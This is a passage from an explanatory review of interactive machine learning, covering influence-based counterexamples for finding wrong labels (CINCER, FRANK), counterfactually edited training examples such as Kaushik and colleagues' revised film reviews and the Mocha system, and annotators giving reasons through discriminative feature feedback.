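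Stable estimates are harder to get for very large models. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports that the raw Hessian still produced unstable estimates in a model that processes images and text. The researchers also tried an empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the labels in the data instead of the model's own probabilities. They built it from 32 examples for about 600 million parameters. It was stable mainly because it left the direction of the gradient almost unchanged (an alignment score of 0.987).

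### Influence compared with similarity

A simpler system would show the earlier example most similar to the disputed one. People can easily see why two applicants with nearly the same experience and marks are comparable. In G's case, both methods would pick F. But the most similar example may have the same label that the person gave the disputed one, and so reveal no conflict. It may also have had little influence on the prediction, so correcting it would barely change the model.

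Choosing examples by influence has the opposite weakness. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, concludes that influential examples are more relevant to the model than similar ones but harder for people to interpret. *RelatIF* (2020) gives an example from a model that guesses the nationality of surnames. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the most influential training examples were Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai. All three are also labelled Russian, but the model misclassifies them as Japanese. Plain influence tends to select such outliers because the model fits them badly and their gradients are large. RelatIF penalises examples that affect the model's predictions in general, and it selected Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov instead. CINCER's restriction on labels rules out some puzzling choices, but it doesn't require the earlier example to look like the disputed one.

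Teso and colleagues compared the options on income records, breast-cancer data, newsgroup posts and pictures of digits and clothing, after corrupting a fifth of the training labels at random. They used the datasets' original labels in place of an annotator's corrections. Cleaning counterexamples along with new items produced cleaner data and better classifiers than checking new items alone. Choosing counterexamples with the Fisher-based method also produced better classifiers than showing the nearest neighbour.

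Random corruption is an easy test, however, because a label flipped at random usually sits among correctly labelled neighbours that contradict it. If an expert misreads the same foreign qualification every time, the wrong labels agree with each other, and there may be no earlier example that contradicts them. Removing one of twenty such labels would also change the model very little, so each would appear to have little influence.

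*AQuA* (2023), an independent benchmark, tested CINCER and three other methods of finding wrong labels on images, text, tables and time series. SimiFeat, which compares an item's label with those of its nearest neighbours, ranked first, and CINCER was a close second. Averaged over the 16 datasets in the results, the two methods' F1 scores for finding corrupted labels were within a point of each other for three of the four kinds of artificial error. For the fourth kind, in which the frequency of errors depended on the item's category, SimiFeat scored 77 and CINCER 70.

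The differences were smaller in the models trained on the cleaned data. When the researchers had corrupted labels uniformly at random, the average F1 was 69.7 without cleaning, 71.1 with CINCER and 69.6 with SimiFeat. CINCER's gain was modest, but the benchmark deleted suspicious items instead of asking anyone to correct them, so it tested whether CINCER flags the right labels but not whether its counterexamples help people fix them.

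Influence estimates can also find doubtful labels in the preference data used to train language models. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for comparisons in which annotators seemed to favour an answer for its length or flattery. They estimated how each comparison affected a model's errors on a small, carefully chosen set of other comparisons. Compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes made this practical for 15,000 comparisons. In the original data, with no errors deliberately added, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. If a system challenged a batch like this and people corrected 80% of the wrong labels, the data would become more accurate as long as they also changed fewer than about 71% of the right labels to wrong ones.

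### FRANK's order of checks

Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, combine challenges with rules and fairness checks. FRANK trains a decision tree that updates after every label, so it can show its reasoning as a readable condition. Each time the user labels a record, such as an application for credit, the system works through these checks in order:

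1. If a rule written by the user's supervisor covers the record, the rule decides the label. The user cannot overrule it.
2. If an earlier record is identical, or differs only in a sensitive attribute such as sex, the two must have the same label. The user has to change the new label or the old one.
3. If neither check applies and the model disagrees with the user, FRANK computes the skeptical score from the two track records and may challenge the label. The user can ask for an explanation and is free to reject the suggestion.

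Once a check has settled the label, the later ones don't run. After each fixed-size batch of records, FRANK also compares how often two groups receive the favourable label. If 40% of men and 25% of women have received credit, the gap is 15 percentage points. FRANK then lists men with favourable labels and women with unfavourable ones whose labels the user might change to narrow the gap. The user decides which to change, but cannot alter labels that the first two checks settled.

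The second check also questions a label by showing an earlier example, as CINCER does, but only when the two cases are nearly identical and their labels conflict. Such pairs are rare. Among 2,000 records, a simulated user who copied the datasets' own labels produced 7 conflicting pairs in one dataset, 42 in another and 39 in the third. Since the experiments treat those labels as correct, a conflict doesn't prove a careless mistake. The two people may have differed in something that the records leave out, or the original decisions may have been unfair.

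In a skeptical challenge, the user can ask to see the decision tree and the condition behind the prediction, or a set of similar records, real or invented. Mazzoni and colleagues call a similar record an example if the model gives it the label the model suggested, and a counterexample if the model gives it the user's label. This reverses CINCER's usage, in which the counterexample supports the model. Showing both kinds lets the user see roughly where the model separates the two labels, as well as the evidence against their answer.

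### FRANK's tests with simulated users

Mazzoni and colleagues tested FRANK on three datasets, Adult (which they treated as credit decisions), COMPAS (reoffending) and HR (promotions). Five programs stood in for users. One always labelled records correctly, one was right 75% of the time, one guessed, and two were classifiers trained on separate records. The programs accepted every skeptical challenge, declined every one or chose at random. In all three cases they complied with the compulsory checks and relabelled a quarter of the records that the group review listed.

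The table gives the accuracy of the final labels for two of the users. The supervisor's rules were switched off for COMPAS because they had lowered accuracy there.

| Simulated user | Dataset | Without FRANK | Declines every challenge | Accepts every challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Adult | 100% | 83% | 78% |
| | COMPAS | 100% | 77% | 52% |
| | HR | 100% | 91% | 89% |
| Right 75% of the time | Adult | 75% | 77% | 78% |
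| | COMPAS | 75% | 64% | 53% |
| | HR | 75% | 83% | 86% |

FRANK's apparently strongest result, the careless user's rise from 75% to 83% accuracy on HR, did not come from counterexamples, because that user rejected every challenge. The group review alone raised the same user's accuracy to 85%. Accuracy probably rose because only 8% of the people in the HR data deserved promotion, so refusing everyone would have scored 92%. A user who gets a quarter of 2,000 records wrong promotes about 460 people by mistake and 120 correctly, so withdrawing a promotion is right about four times in five.

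The results for the perfect user show how much over-reliance could reduce accuracy. A user who accepts every challenge contributes little, because the model's label replaces theirs in each dispute and the model then trains on it. On COMPAS, where each label applies to half of the records, the resulting accuracy of 52% is barely better than guessing. Even when the perfect user rejected every challenge, the other checks reduced accuracy on all three datasets.

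Mazzoni and colleagues reasonably object that accuracy is a poor measure for Adult and COMPAS, because the original labels are discriminatory. For the perfect user who declined challenges on Adult, FRANK narrowed the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable labels from 21 percentage points to 3. Whether this justified losing 17 points of accuracy depends on how many of the changed labels were unjust, which we cannot tell from the data.

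The explanations had a striking effect on the behaviour of one simulated user, which was based on naive Bayes, a simple probability model. The other simulated user was a classifier that copied the labels of the most similar records. The system showed each user five invented examples and five invented counterexamples, and the user accepted the challenge if it agreed with more than half of their labels.

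| Dataset and simulated user | Accepted at random | Accepted with explanations | Accuracy at random | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, naive Bayes | 52% | 94% | 79% | 77% |
| Adult, similar records | 50% | 38% | 77% | 76% |
| COMPAS, naive Bayes | 50% | 94% | 60% | 53% |
| COMPAS, similar records | 50% | 74% | 62% | 59% |

The comparison group accepted suggestions at random, so its rate was bound to be about half, and the 94% measures how often two classifiers agree about invented records. Mazzoni and colleagues nonetheless take the higher acceptance as a sign that the explanations are satisfying. Accuracy fell in all four comparisons, so the explanations did not help these users tell good suggestions from bad ones. On HR, the system almost never challenged either user.

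### What simulated users leave out

Experts may skim, resent being contradicted or choose whichever answer ends the exchange soonest, whereas a simulated user applies the same procedure to every pair. These reactions matter more when the system shows two items, because the expert can remove a contradiction by changing either label. Suppose F and G both deserve an invitation, and the expert has invited G but declined F. Changing F's label makes both labels correct, while changing G's makes both wrong. An expert who picks one at random always makes the labels consistent, but leaves as many errors on average as before. FRANK's simulated users changed the new label 80% of the time and the old one 20%, a ratio that the researchers assumed.

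Effort is also hard to measure in simulations. *ARAIDA* (2024), which describes a tool that suggests labels by analogy with earlier items, estimates human effort by counting the model's wrong suggestions. It acknowledges that actual effort depends on the item and on how obvious the error is, and that timing human annotators would be better. Comparing two applicants takes longer than reconsidering one, so a counterexample needs to be useful enough to justify the extra reading.

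No published study appears to have tested CINCER's or FRANK's counterexamples on real annotators. The four-week trial in Trento used real people, but its challenges showed them only a time and a suggested place. *BRIDGET* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Pisa, implemented FRANK's successor and again tested it with synthetic experts.

### Showing earlier cases to real people

Content moderation provides better evidence. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) studied whether people decide more accurately using past cases than using written guidelines. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether comments should stay up, and 60 people from two population groups to rate how toxic posts were. For each new item, the software retrieved earlier items with similar text, and the participant marked which were applicable precedents. The participant then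 made a decision, which did not have to follow the precedents.

Chen and Zhang tested two versions of the process. When the marked precedents determined the outcome, accuracy was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points higher than with guidelines in four of the five groups. When participants' own final decisions counted, no group showed a statistically significant improvement. Participants seem to have been good at judging which earlier cases applied, but less good at following them. This is discouraging for CINCER and for FRANK's skeptical challenges, which let the person disregard the example, and more encouraging for FRANK's compulsory consistency check.

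The comparison is limited because participants saw the cases before they answered, so they had no earlier answer to defend. The method also treats past decisions as correct, whereas CINCER shows an earlier example partly because its label may be wrong. Making that example binding would spread the errors the system is meant to find.

People can find errors among earlier labels when a tool points them to likely ones. In *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018), ten participants searched a collection of handwritten digits for planted mistakes, using a display that grouped similar images and compared their labels with a classifier's predictions. They also found real mistakes in the collection, which researchers had used for years. Digits are easy to judge by eye, so applicants or medical scans would be a harder test.

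An influential example may also lead people to conclude that relabelling is the wrong fix. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) asked participants how they would use such examples to repair a model's error, and their answers depended on what they thought had caused it. Those who suspected a wrong label wanted to correct it and retrain, but others proposed collecting more data, reweighting existing examples or finding out which features had misled the model. An expert who sees F beside G may likewise decide that both labels are right and that the deciding fact was in the covering letters, which the software never received.

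## What do invented counterfactual examples add to real ones?

A real earlier case usually differs from the item under discussion in several ways, so it can't show which difference matters. Suppose the expert has declined applicant F, who has 2 years' experience and 90 marks, and invited someone with 8 years and 70 marks. These decisions are equally consistent with valuing experience and with an unusual preference for lower marks.

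The other invited applicant, with 6 years and 90 marks, matches F better because their marks are the same. But the two people may still differ in ways the software doesn't record. For example, a good covering letter may have decided the case. Asking about F with five years' experience instead of two keeps both the marks and the letter the same, so only the extra years can explain a switch to "invite". If the answer is still "decline", experience may be irrelevant, or five years may not be enough.

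Closely matched real pairs become scarce as files record more facts. Suppose each file records 20 yes-or-no facts, each true of half the applicants and independent of the others. A pool of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs. The chance that two applicants differ in one particular fact and agree on the other 19 is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. On average, the pool would contain about half a pair that differs only in a given fact.

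Invented applicants also fill gaps in the pool. After the expert has labelled F, the averaging model would invite anyone with 90 marks and more than 3 years' experience. If the expert would invite F with 5 years but not with 4, the system can find out in two questions that the model's cut-off is at least a year too low for that mark. In CAIPI, the method for correcting a model's reasons, altered copies keep the original label, whereas here the system asks the expert to label each altered applicant.

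### Near misses and blended digits

Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis used this idea in a program that learned to recognise structures made of toy blocks. A teacher showed the program an arch and then a "near miss", which failed to be an arch for one reason, such as the two uprights touching. Since little else had changed, the program could conclude that the uprights of an arch must not touch. The teacher chose the near misses, so this was machine teaching.

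There were theoretical reasons to let the system invent examples. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, note that fitting a certain kind of small neural network to labelled examples alone is computationally intractable in general. Baum had proved that a learner could avoid this difficulty for networks with up to four hidden units (the units between input and output) if it could also request labels for examples it invented. One such method takes an example of each label and does a binary search along the line between them.

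In 1992, Baum and Lang asked people about invented images of handwritten digits. According to *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015), they expected a plain binary search to produce many wrong answers, so they let each person scan through the images between, say, a 5 and a 7 and click on one at the edge of recognisability. The results were poor, and Baum and Lang suggested that the question was beyond human competence. Ko's lecture slides, *Active Learning* (2016), describe the invented images as hybrids that contained no recognisable symbols.

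Many researchers concluded that invented queries were useless in practice. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* reasonably objects that labelling images halfway between two digits was an unintuitive task, and that other questions might suit people better. An image halfway between a 5 and a 7 is a smudge, but the halfway point between F and the invited applicant with 8 years and 70 marks is an ordinary applicant with 5 years and 80 marks.

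Text has a similar problem, because a classifier may represent a sentence as a list of numbers, and changing one of them doesn't produce a new sentence. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) points out that earlier work made small changes to existing examples by altering these numbers, so the results couldn't be shown to a human annotator. It proposes changing the text itself, so that every query is readable.

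### Film reviews with reversed verdicts

People can also write the counterfactual examples, and theirs are much more likely to be readable. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired online workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker raised a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, and another changed a "fantastic" underwater world to one that was "supposed to be fantastic". Each revision took about five minutes, and the final dataset contained 2,440 pairs of reviews.

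Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on different mixtures of these reviews. The table gives the accuracy of two of them, a Bi-LSTM (an older type of neural network for text) and BERT (a language model already trained on a large amount of other text).

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
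| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on revised ones. Doubling the number of original reviews barely helped, but adding revised reviews to the training data raised its accuracy on revised reviews to 92%. BERT had much less room to improve because it was already more accurate on revised reviews.

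The improvement came partly from classifiers no longer relying on words such as "horror" and "romantic". In the original reviews, "horror" occurred more often in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so simple classifiers used a film's genre to predict whether its review was positive. The workers didn't change these words because they don't express an opinion. Each word then appeared in both the positive and negative versions of the same review, so it no longer predicted the label.

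The benefit extended to other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Training on the mixed set of reviews beat training on the same number of original film reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Amazon reviews, the Bi-LSTM's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.7% and BERT's from 80.0% to 85.1%.

### Why the benefit often fails to generalise

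Later tests on a different task were less favourable. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs collected by Kaushik and colleagues, made up of 1,700 originals and edited versions of them. On sentence pairs from other sources, this model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, though it did do better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

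Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a minimal edit repeats most of the original wording, so it adds little new language. The edited dataset contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary dataset of the same size.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identify another cause. Edits help a model to ignore whatever stays the same, but some of what stays the same may be relevant. In hiring, suppose the system trains only on two pairs that vary experience:

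- F, with 90 marks, whom the expert declines with 2 years' experience and invites with 5.
- An applicant with 70 marks, whom the expert invites with 8 years' experience and declines with 1.

The invited applicants then average 6.5 years of experience and 80 marks, and the declined ones 1.5 years and 80 marks. Since the average marks are equal, the averaging model gives marks no weight. It invites everyone with more than 4 years of experience, even somebody with 10 marks out of 100.

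Joshi and He prove a similar result for a linear model in which relevant and irrelevant features predict the label equally well in the training data. If people edit only some of the relevant features, the rest look irrelevant. The edited data then gives a worse model than ordinary data whenever the edited features account for less than about 77% of the relevant signal, measured by the squared distance between the two labels' averages.

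Their experiments on real text show the same effect. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on other insertions, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 74.9%. On edits that changed a negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the second 69.3%. Mixing more types of edit, with the same total number of examples, improved accuracy on text from other sources.

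More varied edits should therefore help, and there are usually many ways to reverse a label. When Kaushik and colleagues gave two workers the same film review, their edits overlapped by only about a quarter, but the final dataset kept one edited version of each review. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) allows larger, looser edits, which improved generalisation in sentiment classification more than minimal edits did.

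Edits can also introduce false associations. The edited sentence pairs contained even more contradictions with words like "not" than the originals. Models trained on them scored 55.7% on cases where a sentence had a negation but no contradiction, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

The gains are also likely to be smaller with larger datasets and stronger models. Joshi and He found an advantage in natural language inference only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. On text from other sources, BERT scored 60.2% when trained on edited data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data. RoBERTa, which had learned from more text beforehand, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Counterfactual examples therefore look most promising at the start of training, when a person has labelled very little.

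### How Mocha tests its own rules

Kaushik and colleagues collected all their edits before training a model. *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop*, a survey by Wang, Choi and colleagues (2021), lists no system that used counterfactual examples to update a model continuously. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, by Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2025), introduces Mocha, a system that does. In the introductory example, a person defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between. Mocha asks about grilled cheese, because the definition excludes it for having no meat but a language model classifies it as a sandwich. The person may then widen the definition to allow any filling.

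In practice, Mocha classifies short texts, such as sentences from reviews of restaurants and shops. It works as follows:

1. The user labels some sentences. After every ten labels, the system learns readable rules, for example that a sentence is about "products" if it contains "delicious", "good" or a synonym.
2. When the user labels a sentence such as "Breakfast was delicious", the language model GPT-4o lists phrases that fit the rule but suit another label. For "price", it might suggest "good but overpriced".
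3. GPT-4o rewrites the sentence to include one of these phrases, with as few other changes as possible.
4. The system discards any new sentence that no longer matches the rule or that doesn't seem to deserve the new label.
5. The user accepts or rejects the suggested label for each remaining sentence, and the system retrains.

Each surviving sentence is a likely counterexample to the system's rule. In Angluin's version of this exchange, the expert had to find the counterexample. Mocha uses a language model to find it, so the person only has to judge the result. Because Mocha's edits always satisfy the current rule, they mainly expose rules that are too broad. They are less likely to expose a rule that is too narrow, like the sandwich rule that excluded grilled cheese.

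Mocha displays several edited versions of a sentence below the original so that the user can label them as a batch. Unchanged words are grey and new words are black. Words that match the faulty rule are shown in the colour of the original label, so the user can see why the current model would get the sentence wrong.

### Eighteen people using Mocha

Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested Mocha with 18 people, all but one of whom had some experience of machine learning. Half labelled Yelp reviews by topic and half labelled passages from tales by emotion. Each person spent 25 minutes with each of three versions, in varying order:

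- Edits that GPT-4o made without the rules, with no highlighting.
- Edits based on the rules, with no highlighting.
- Edits based on the rules, with the changed words highlighted.

People labelled an average of 84.6 items with the highlighted version, compared with 70.8 and 69.7 with the other two. They spent about as long on the first sentence in a batch in all three versions, but finished the whole batch significantly faster with highlighting. In the think-aloud recordings, they generally skipped the grey words. They also rated the highlighted version as more useful and said it taught them more about the data. Their ratings of mental workload and ease of use didn't differ significantly between versions.

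This is fairly good evidence that highlighting speeds up labelling, at least in short sessions. The rules alone saved no time. The statistical test used to compare the times was designed for separate groups, but the same people used every version, so its very low p-values may overstate the certainty. All three versions used invented sentences, so the study can't show that people label invented sentences faster than real ones.

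The evidence that invented examples improve the model is weaker. Adding the labelled edits to the training data raised the model's F1 score for 16 of the 18 people, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.72. Average precision rose from 0.63 to 0.87, and average recall, the share of true cases that the model finds, rose from 0.47 to 0.64. Precision rose more than recall, as one would expect from edits that expose overly broad rules. But the comparison model had fewer labels, and labelling the same number of additional real sentences might have helped as much.

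Edited examples helped one participant correct a false association. The system had learned to label passages containing "sister" as fearful. The participant labelled invented passages that mentioned a sister but were not fearful, and the system eventually replaced the rule with ones based on words such as "frighten". Other participants changed their own definitions. One decided, after seeing the edits, that "service" should also cover remarks about the staff.

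Seeing the original beside the edit can also influence the label. One participant marked an edited passage as both sad and fearful because of the story in the original, and said that without that context "sad" alone would have seemed right. The classifier receives only the edited passage, so it can't learn how the original affected the label. Mocha's suggested labels may influence people too.

### A simulation with real sentences for comparison

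An earlier simulation, reported in *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues, 2024), provides some of the missing comparisons. It tested Mocha's method of generating edits on three datasets, using the datasets' own labels in place of a person's. The table gives F1 scores for a BERT classifier after 30 and 150 labelled real texts.

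| Dataset | Real texts labelled | Random choice | Uncertainty sampling | Edits without rules | Edits based on rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 30 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.25 | **0.49** |
| | 150 | 0.48 | 0.53 | **0.54** | 0.52 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 30 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.33 | **0.51** |
| | 150 | 0.24 | 0.25 | **0.68** | 0.66 |
| Tweets by emotion | 30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.32 | **0.36** |
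| | 150 | 0.63 | **0.69** | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The rule-based edits gave the best model on every dataset with 30 labels, but on none with 150. For the voice-assistant requests, both kinds of edit still gave far better models at 150 labels than real texts alone. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that the edits begin to repeat patterns the classifier has already seen, and advise switching back to real data at that point.

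The label counts in the table include only the real texts. The system added the edits, with labels from a language model, without any human effort, so the classifiers in the last two columns also trained on more examples. Mocha's users label each edit themselves, so the advantage per human answer would be smaller.

### Drawing an arrow instead of writing an example

An annotator can also supply a counterfactual without creating a new item. *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface for this from the University of Bristol. The interface plots the labelled items as points and colours the background to show the model's current predictions. The annotator can pause training, select a point and draw an arrow in the direction its label should change. For F, the arrow would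 point towards more experience.

The arrow adds a penalty to training whenever the model contradicts it. If $f(x)$ is the model's probability of "invite" and $d$ is the arrow, the slope of $f$ along the arrow is $d \cdot \nabla f(x)$. For a declined applicant such as F, the penalty is

$$\left|\,1 - \tanh\!\big(20\, d \cdot \nabla f(x)\big)\right|.$$

The function $\tanh$ turns large positive values into nearly 1 and large negative values into nearly −1. The penalty is 0.04 if an extra year of experience raises the probability of "invite" by 0.1, and 1.96 if the extra year lowers it by the same amount. For an invited applicant the signs reverse, because the probability should then fall along the arrow.

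This uses the comparison better than two separate labels do. The averaging model treats F and the invented version of F as unrelated applicants, whereas the arrow shows how the prediction should change between them. It also avoids implausible examples, because nobody has to judge an invented applicant. But the arrow doesn't show how much more experience F needs, and the penalty applies only to the slope at F's position.

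Erskine and colleagues demonstrate the interface on artificial data with two features and clearly separated groups, in one case with only nine labelled points. They did not test it with users. Their training method also works on the film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, where the direction runs from the original review to the revised one. But people can't draw such arrows by hand for reviews, because a review has too many dimensions to plot.

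### Edits that go wrong

An edit may be implausible. Giving F five years' experience makes no sense if F left school two years ago, and an expert asked about such an applicant may answer carelessly or react to the contradiction. Language models now produce much more convincing edits than the blended digits of 1992. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a language model to insert flaws into the reasoning of research papers. Human annotators checked 92 of these edits, from ten papers, and judged 91.3% plausible and 88% to have damaged the reasoning as intended. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately on both questions.

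An 88% success rate is high for such a difficult task. But a system that trained on these edits automatically would mislabel about one in eight, which is a good reason to have a person check them.

An edit may also change too little. In the simulation of Mocha's method, 98% of the edited Yelp reviews acquired the new label, but only 45% lost the original one. A sentence that describes breakfast as "good but overpriced" is about both products and price. If the system records only "price", the classifier wrongly learns that the sentence isn't about products.

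The opposite fault, changing too much, is harder to notice. A language model that rewrites F's covering letter to mention five years' experience may also make it more confident and better organised. If the expert then invites F, the reason could be the experience or the style. One check would be to have the model rewrite the letter in the same way without changing the experience. If the expert's answer still changes, the rewriting caused it. The study of research papers used a similar comparison, with edits that did not affect the soundness of the reasoning.

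Automatic checks don't fully replace human ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model label a text, edit it so that the label should change, and label the edited version. This measures whether the edit changes the model's own label, but a person may disagree with both labels. Human ratings of edits are often scarce. *iFlip* (2026), which improves edits over several rounds of feedback, had three people rate edits of ten news articles, too few to estimate how often edits fail.

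Training on failed counterfactual edits can make a classifier perform much worse than training on no edits. In the simulation, a BERT classifier scored 0.21 after 120 labels when it trained on unfiltered edits of Yelp reviews, and 0.45 when it trained on randomly chosen real reviews with no edits. With all the filters applied to the edits, it scored 0.50.

Even perfect edits can make the training data unrepresentative. Suppose the expert invites 10 of 100 applicants, and the system adds one edited copy of each applicant with the opposite label. The training data then contains 100 invitations and 100 refusals, although the expert invites only 10% of real applicants. If the edited applicants otherwise resembled real ones with the same label, a model trained on this data would give a score of 0.5 to applicants whose real probability of being invited was only 0.1. Giving the invitations less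 weight in training would correct this.

The edited applicants would differ somewhat from real ones, though. Most would lie close to the boundary between the two labels, and edited text often has a recognisable style. BERT distinguished original film reviews from the workers' revisions with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The expert should therefore measure the finished model's accuracy on a random sample of real applicants only.

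## Can training by labelled examples and objections count as a conversation?

Dix and colleagues write that when an expert supplies training data and the system responds with conflicting cases, the result is "a form of 'conversation' where each utterance is a labeled data item". The cautious quotation marks around "conversation" are theirs, and the remark is a single sentence in a list of ways in which people pass knowledge to AI systems. When a system questions a label, the expert can usually only keep it or change it, and most of their paper concerns the lack of a way for the expert to explain why.

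### From a label to a reason in six steps

Dix and colleagues sketch how a reason could enter a dispute. In the hiring example, suppose the expert has declined F (2 years, 90 marks) and now invites G (3 years, 80 marks). The six steps are then:

1. The expert labels G "invite", and the system finds that this seems to conflict with an earlier label.
2. The system asks whether the expert is sure.
3. The expert confirms the invitation.
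4. The system shows F, a very similar applicant whom the expert declined.
5. The expert replies that G has more experience.
6. The system looks for a declined applicant whom this reason does not separate from G. It finds one with 3 years and 20 marks, and the expert replies that G's mark is much higher.

The system now has two reasons, which together suggest inviting applicants whose experience is above a threshold somewhere between 2 and 3 years and whose mark is above a threshold somewhere between 20 and 80. This rule fits all six labels. The expert never had to formulate it, and in each reply only mentioned a difference between two applicants on the screen.

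FRANK already implements the first four steps, although only simulated users have gone through them. Dix and colleagues pose the last two as a question for research.

### Why a stated difference is worth more than two labels

Without the expert's reasons, the system learns only that the expert declined F and invited G, and the averaging model cannot reproduce those decisions. Adding G to the invited group moves the group's average to 5.7 years and 80 marks. The model then scores F at 0.51 and G at 0.54, so it would invite both.

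The expert's reason suggests how to correct the model. If the model gives each year of experience 10% more weight, F's score falls to 0.49 and G's to 0.52, which matches the labels. With two facts on file, a system could find this adjustment by trial and error. With more facts, F and G would probably differ in several ways, and the expert's reason would show which difference mattered.

Dix and colleagues object to storing the reply as two separate reasons, "G because of experience" and "F because of a lack of it", because this leaves out what the two applicants share. F and G both have high marks, so the expert has said only that experience decides between applicants with marks like these. Nothing follows from this about an experienced applicant with 20 marks, so the sixth step is needed.

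Learning theorists have studied a similar exchange, called discriminative feature feedback, since 2018. The system predicts a label for each new item and justifies it with an earlier item that has the same label. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that is true of the new item but not of the earlier one. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives the example of a system that mistakes a horse for a zebra and shows an earlier zebra as its reason. The teacher replies that the new animal has no stripes.

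Giving a system reasons as well as labels can greatly reduce its mistakes. Suppose each application file records 1,000 yes-or-no facts, and the same one decides every application. A system that receives only labels can rule out half of the candidate facts with each mistake, but in the worst case it still makes nine mistakes. A system that also receives reasons makes one, because the expert names the deciding fact the first time the system is wrong. As the files record more facts, the worst-case number of mistakes from labels alone grows without limit, while the system given reasons still makes only one. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that a gap this large can occur.

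They also analyse a more realistic case, in which the invited applicants fall into $R$ groups, each defined by at most $M$ conditions, and the expert declines everyone else. The best system then makes at most $R \times M$ mistakes, however many facts the files contain. With two groups of three conditions each, the limit is six mistakes.

These limits assume that the teacher never errs. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) allows the teacher to behave arbitrarily on some items and gives algorithms that cope when the items form a small number of groups. But Bar Oz and colleagues show that for some problems that a system could learn quickly from a perfect teacher, no method is guaranteed to bring the system's rate of mistakes down to the teacher's own error rate, however long it trains. This matters in practice because experts can give wrong reasons as well as wrong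 labels.

### Where a reason could go in a model

Most training algorithms accept only items and labels. Dix and colleagues suggest changes that would let two kinds of model use reasons too.

In a decision tree, the property that the expert named should appear among the tests that lead to the item's label. Suppose the files also record the month of application, and G applied in March and F in June. An ordinary tree might separate the two by month and still fit every label. Dix and colleagues consider three ways to make it test experience instead:

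- The algorithm can give tests on experience a higher score when it compares possible tests. This makes such a test likelier but doesn't guarantee it.
- It can put the test at the top of the tree. Every applicant then faces it, although the expert mentioned experience in only one comparison, and there is little room for different reasons about other applicants.
- It can build the tree as usual and repair it afterwards. Starting from G's place at the bottom, it moves up to the nearest point where applicants with and without enough experience are still together, inserts the test just above and rebuilds the part below.

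For a neural network, they propose reserving one internal unit for the expert's concept, in a narrow layer where the network has to summarise its input. This also works for concepts that are not in the files. Suppose the network calculates a value of 0.3 for G, but the expert says that G has "enough experience for this team", which sets the unit's value to 1. Training passes the 1 to the later layers and adjusts the earlier layers to reduce the error of 0.7. When the expert gives no reason for an applicant, training runs as usual.

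Of these proposals, only the higher score has been implemented, in the version of Query-by-Browsing that lets users mark columns and cells as important. By marking a wage cell, a user can say "I chose this row because of its wage", but still can't say that two rows differ because of their wages. Dix describes the feature but doesn't measure whether it improves the queries.

### What else a conversation requires

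Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, defines a dialogue as a goal-directed conversation in which two parties take turns and each move responds to the previous one. Ordinary active learning barely meets this definition, because the system's next question depends on earlier answers only through the retrained model. The averaging model stores only two averages, so the same labels produce the same model in any order. Order does matter in the six-step exchange, where "Yes" makes no sense without the question before it, and "G has more experience" makes no sense until the system has brought up F.

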